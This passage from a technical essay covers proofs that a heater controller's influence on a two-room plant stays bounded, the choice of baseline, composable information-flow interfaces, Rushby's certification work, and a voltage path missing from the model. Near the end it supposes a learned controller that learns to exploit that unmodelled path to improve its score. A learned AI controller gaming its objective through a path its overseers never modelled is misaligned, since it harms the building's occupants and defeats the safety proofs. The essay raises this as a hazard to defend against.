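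This is about 0.001 after six minutes and 0.05 after an hour, and it never exceeds 1/6. For a nonlinear plant, a certificate over pairs of states can provide the bound.

The time limit matters most when effects accumulate. No δ bounds the total warmth a vaccine in room 2 receives over unlimited time, but over 100 hours that total differs by less than 17 degree-hours.

A designer may care only whether room 2 stays within some limit, such as never being more than 5 degrees warmer than outdoors. This predicate is preserved if, for each initial state and each choice of the other inputs, either every permitted u keeps room 2 within the limit or none does. If other heat sources hold room 2 at 4.9 degrees above outdoors while the heater is off, the heater can raise it to at most 4.98, so the limit holds for every u. If they hold it at 4.95, the heater can raise it to 5.03, so the predicate is not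 preserved. A bound on the heater's influence therefore proves that the predicate is preserved only where the margin from the limit is larger than the bound.

A safety theorem that covers every permitted command also proves this property, because the condition is then true in every run. Where no safety proof is available, proving that u affects no variable in the condition is enough. The robust safety of Xiang and colleagues is related, but it compares whole systems instead of pairs of runs.

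A preserved predicate permits any change that stays on one side of the limit. With a strong enough heater, a controller could change room 2's temperature by several degrees without violating the property.

### The choice of baseline

For strict noninterference, it makes no difference which command serves as the baseline. Once a tolerance is allowed, the answer depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Largest change in x₂ |
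|---|---|
| heater off (u = 0) | 1/12 of a degree |
| reference controller that holds u at 0.5 | 1/8 of a degree |
| any other permitted course of u | 1/6 of a degree |

The choice of baseline can also reverse the verdict on a controller. Suppose the pipes in room 2 freeze on a cold night unless the room stays at least 0.05 degrees warmer than outdoors. A reference controller that runs the heater at full power keeps the room 0.083 degrees warmer. A controller that leaves the heater off has no effect compared with u = 0, but it freezes the pipes compared with the reference controller. A controller that also runs the heater at full power changes x₂ by 0.083 degrees compared with u = 0, but has no effect compared with the reference controller.

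Goguen and Meseguer's definition deletes the controller's commands, which does not always have the same effect as setting them to zero. In a hybrid program, deleting the instruction that sets u leaves u at its previous value, so a heater that was at full power when the comparison began stays at full power in the baseline. Whoever states the property therefore has to decide what "doing nothing" means for each actuator.

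Rushby's 1999 report gives two benchmarks for partitioning. The first requires a shared computer to contain faults as effectively as a system in which each function has its own processor and dedicated communication lines. The second requires a function to behave the same whatever software the other partitions hold, even if they are empty. Rushby considers the two very similar for isolated functions, but they differ for functions that share a plant. An autothrottle and an autopilot on separate computers meet the first benchmark, but they fail a literal reading of the second because switching off the autothrottle changes the autopilot's readings and hence its commands.

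For an unknown controller, comparing every pair of permitted commands is a good default. The resulting bound applies to every permitted baseline and is at most twice the bound for any one of them. A reference controller is a better baseline when other people rely on what it provides, such as heat for the pipes.

### Combining guarantees

A large plant has too many parts to analyse at once, so designers want to prove properties of each part and combine the results. *Information-Flow Interfaces* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2020) gives rules for doing this when the properties state that one variable does not influence another.

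Each component has an interface with three lists of forbidden flows:

- Assumptions are flows that the component's surroundings must not create.
- Guarantees are flows that the component itself must not create.
- Properties are flows that the component and its surroundings must not create together.

An interface is well formed if no chain of permitted flows that alternates between the component and its environment produces a flow that violates the properties.

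One example is a car immobiliser, which uses a secret key to prove its identity to the engine's control unit. The two units communicate over a shared bus, which the key must not reach. In a first design, the team that builds both units only assumes that the units' environment will not pass the key to the bus. But the bus accepts data from both units, so the key could reach it through either. The parts become compatible once each unit guarantees that the key does not flow to its output.

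This guarantee would be false if "flow" meant any influence, because the immobiliser's encrypted reply depends on the key. Bartocci and colleagues leave the meaning of "flow" open, so users of the method must choose a definition that permits encryption and check that it still composes.

Two interfaces are compatible if they share no outputs and their combined guarantees satisfy every assumption about a variable that one of them supplies. Bartocci and colleagues prove that combining compatible, well-formed interfaces gives another well-formed interface, and that designers can add components in any order. A team can also replace its interface with one that assumes less and guarantees more, and the rest of the design remains valid. Separate teams can therefore work without knowing each other's choices.

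These rules cover whether a flow exists but not how large it is. Bounds can be combined too. Let M₁ and M₂ be the largest changes in the two rooms' temperatures compared with a run in which the heater is off. From its own equation alone, each room provides a guarantee that depends on what its neighbour does:

M₁ ≤ (1 + 0.1M₂)/1.1

M₂ ≤ 0.1M₁/1.1

Substituting the second into the first gives M₁ ≤ 10/11 + M₁/121, so M₁ is at most 11/12 and M₂ at most 1/12. These bounds equal the exact values from the analysis of the whole plant, although neither guarantee required solving both equations together.

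Each room's bound depends on the other's, but this circular argument still gives a bound because an effect that travels to the neighbouring room and back shrinks to 1/121 of its size. If the rooms lost no heat to the outdoors (h = 0), the effect would return at full size and the two guarantees would give no bound. None exists in that case, because the heat would accumulate without limit.

Components can also fail, and their guarantees may then no longer hold. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) proposes that each component have a normal guarantee and one or more weaker ones for abnormal conditions. A thrust reverser, for example, may use readings from the engine controller but must behave safely if those readings stop or become corrupt. A failure in one component must not cause a chain of worse failures in others. In the two-room example, suppose someone leaves a door open and k rises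 from 0.1 to 1. The heater can then change x₂ by a third of a degree instead of a twelfth. A designer could state 1/12 as the normal guarantee and 1/3 as the abnormal one, and check that everything in room 2 can tolerate the larger change.

### A voltage missing from the model

All these proofs are about a model, which may leave out a path. Suppose the heater shares its electricity supply with a pump that drains a pit in the cellar. Groundwater flows into the pit at 9.9 litres a minute, and the pump removes up to 10 litres a minute at 230 volts, so the water level falls. But the heater at full power lowers the voltage by 2 per cent, and the pump slows in proportion, to 9.8 litres a minute. The pit then gains 6 litres of water an hour. If it has room for another 100 litres, it overflows after about 17 hours.

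Now suppose the model contains the rooms and the pump but not the voltage. While there is water in the pit, its volume z obeys

z′ = 9.9 − 10 litres per minute.

Nothing in this equation depends on u, directly or indirectly. The dependency graph has no path from the heater to the pit, and every product in the derivative test is zero. In the self-composed program, z stays equal in both copies. The worst-case gain is zero, and in the model a pit that starts with room to spare never overflows. The kernel also works correctly, because the heater's software writes only to u. The cellar would still flood, even though a theorem prover would correctly accept all these proofs.

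Adding the voltage V gives

V = 230(1 − 0.02|u|)

z′ = 9.9 − 10V/230 = −0.1 + 0.2|u| litres per minute.

Two courses of u can now make the volume differ by 12 litres an hour, or 12T litres after T hours. The earlier bound of zero was correct for the paths in the original model. The bound for the missing path cannot be calculated until someone adds that path to the model, because it depends on the 2 per cent voltage drop, which the original model omits.

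Engineers who suspect a voltage drop but have not measured it can include it as an unknown. If they assume the drop is at most 5 per cent, which anyone with a voltmeter can check, the bound becomes 30 litres an hour. They cannot include or bound the effect of a path that nobody has thought of.

Interfaces help in the same limited way. Suppose the pump's interface lists the voltage as an input and assumes that the heater does not affect it. The pump is then incompatible with an electricity supply in which the heater can change the voltage, and this mismatch reveals the problem before anyone builds the system. If neither interface mentions voltage, the pump and the supply appear compatible and the problem goes undetected.

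Rushby has repeatedly warned about such omissions. The slides *Compositional Assurance* call for assurance that designers have not overlooked any interfaces, such as interaction through the plant. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby says an interface's definition should include assumptions about the plant, and cites the Ariane 5 failure, which arose from differences between that rocket and Ariane 4.

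*Modular Certification* gives the example of Concorde's tyres, which normally affect the rest of the aircraft by carrying its weight on the runway and giving off heat after take-off. A disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. An engineer who studied only the normal interface would have no reason to consider the tanks.

### The case for and against such proofs

The best argument for proving confinement is that the proof does not require understanding the controller. If the plant's equations and the limits on u are right, the temperature of room 2 changes by at most a sixth of a degree, whether the controller is a simple thermostat or a network whose behaviour nobody can explain. Retraining the network does not invalidate the proof. Trusting the controller then requires trusting only a few claims about the wall, the heater and the kernel, each of which an engineer can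 test.

Formal analysis can also reveal assumptions designers did not know they were making. *Composing Safe Systems?* (Rushby, 2011) analyses a pair of processors that perform the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. Rushby began with no assumptions and had a model checker search for cases in which a wrong result could go undetected. Each case exposed a missing assumption, and after adding four, Rushby could verify the design. In one case, both processors work correctly but receive different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result. Comparing the inputs as well as the results removes this fault. Rushby points out that the usual simplified model, which replaces the calculation with something like x + 1, would have hidden this fault.

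Formal analysis can find many leaks and errors. Bohrer and Platzer found the leak in FREEDM's published controller by analysing a model of it. Zhao reports that the team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel found 144 bugs in its C code during the proof and 16 during testing. No comparable count exists for models of plants.

The best argument against relying on such proofs is that they may be weakest against the most dangerous interactions. Rushby divides unexpected interactions into those that use an unanticipated path and those that involve unanticipated behaviour on a known path. A proof about the plant's equations deals well with the second kind. Partitioning blocks many paths of the first kind inside a computer, but a kernel cannot block physical paths, such as the air in a building or the current in its wiring.

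Even Rushby's pair of processors has a path of this kind. The part that delivers the input to both could be just a soldered joint between two wires. If the joint adds resistance, it lowers the voltage, and one processor may read a 1 where the other reads a 0. A model in which every signal is exactly 0 or 1 cannot represent the lowered voltage, but it can represent the result by letting the two inputs differ.

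Omitted paths are more worrying when the controller is learned. An engineer who writes a thermostat by hand is unlikely to exploit a voltage drop by accident. But training on a real building rewards any behavior that improves the score, so a network could learn to slow the pump by causing a voltage drop, even if its designers never considered voltage and the training program did not represent it. A proof based on a model that omits this path would not rule out such behavior.

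Confining a controller to its intended actuators does not guarantee safety. Rushby notes that partitioning alone is enough only for properties about the absence of information flow, and that most kinds of safety depend on how several components interact. This is why, as of 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration certified complete aircraft and engines rather than their separate components.

These objections are a reason to test the plant as well as prove theorems about it. Running the heater at full power for a day while recording every meter in the building would probably have revealed the rising water in the cellar. Such a test can find only effects that a meter records within that day, but the tester does not have to guess the path in advance. Once the path is known, giving the pump its own electricity supply would make the original model, and the proofs based on it, correct for the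 cellar.
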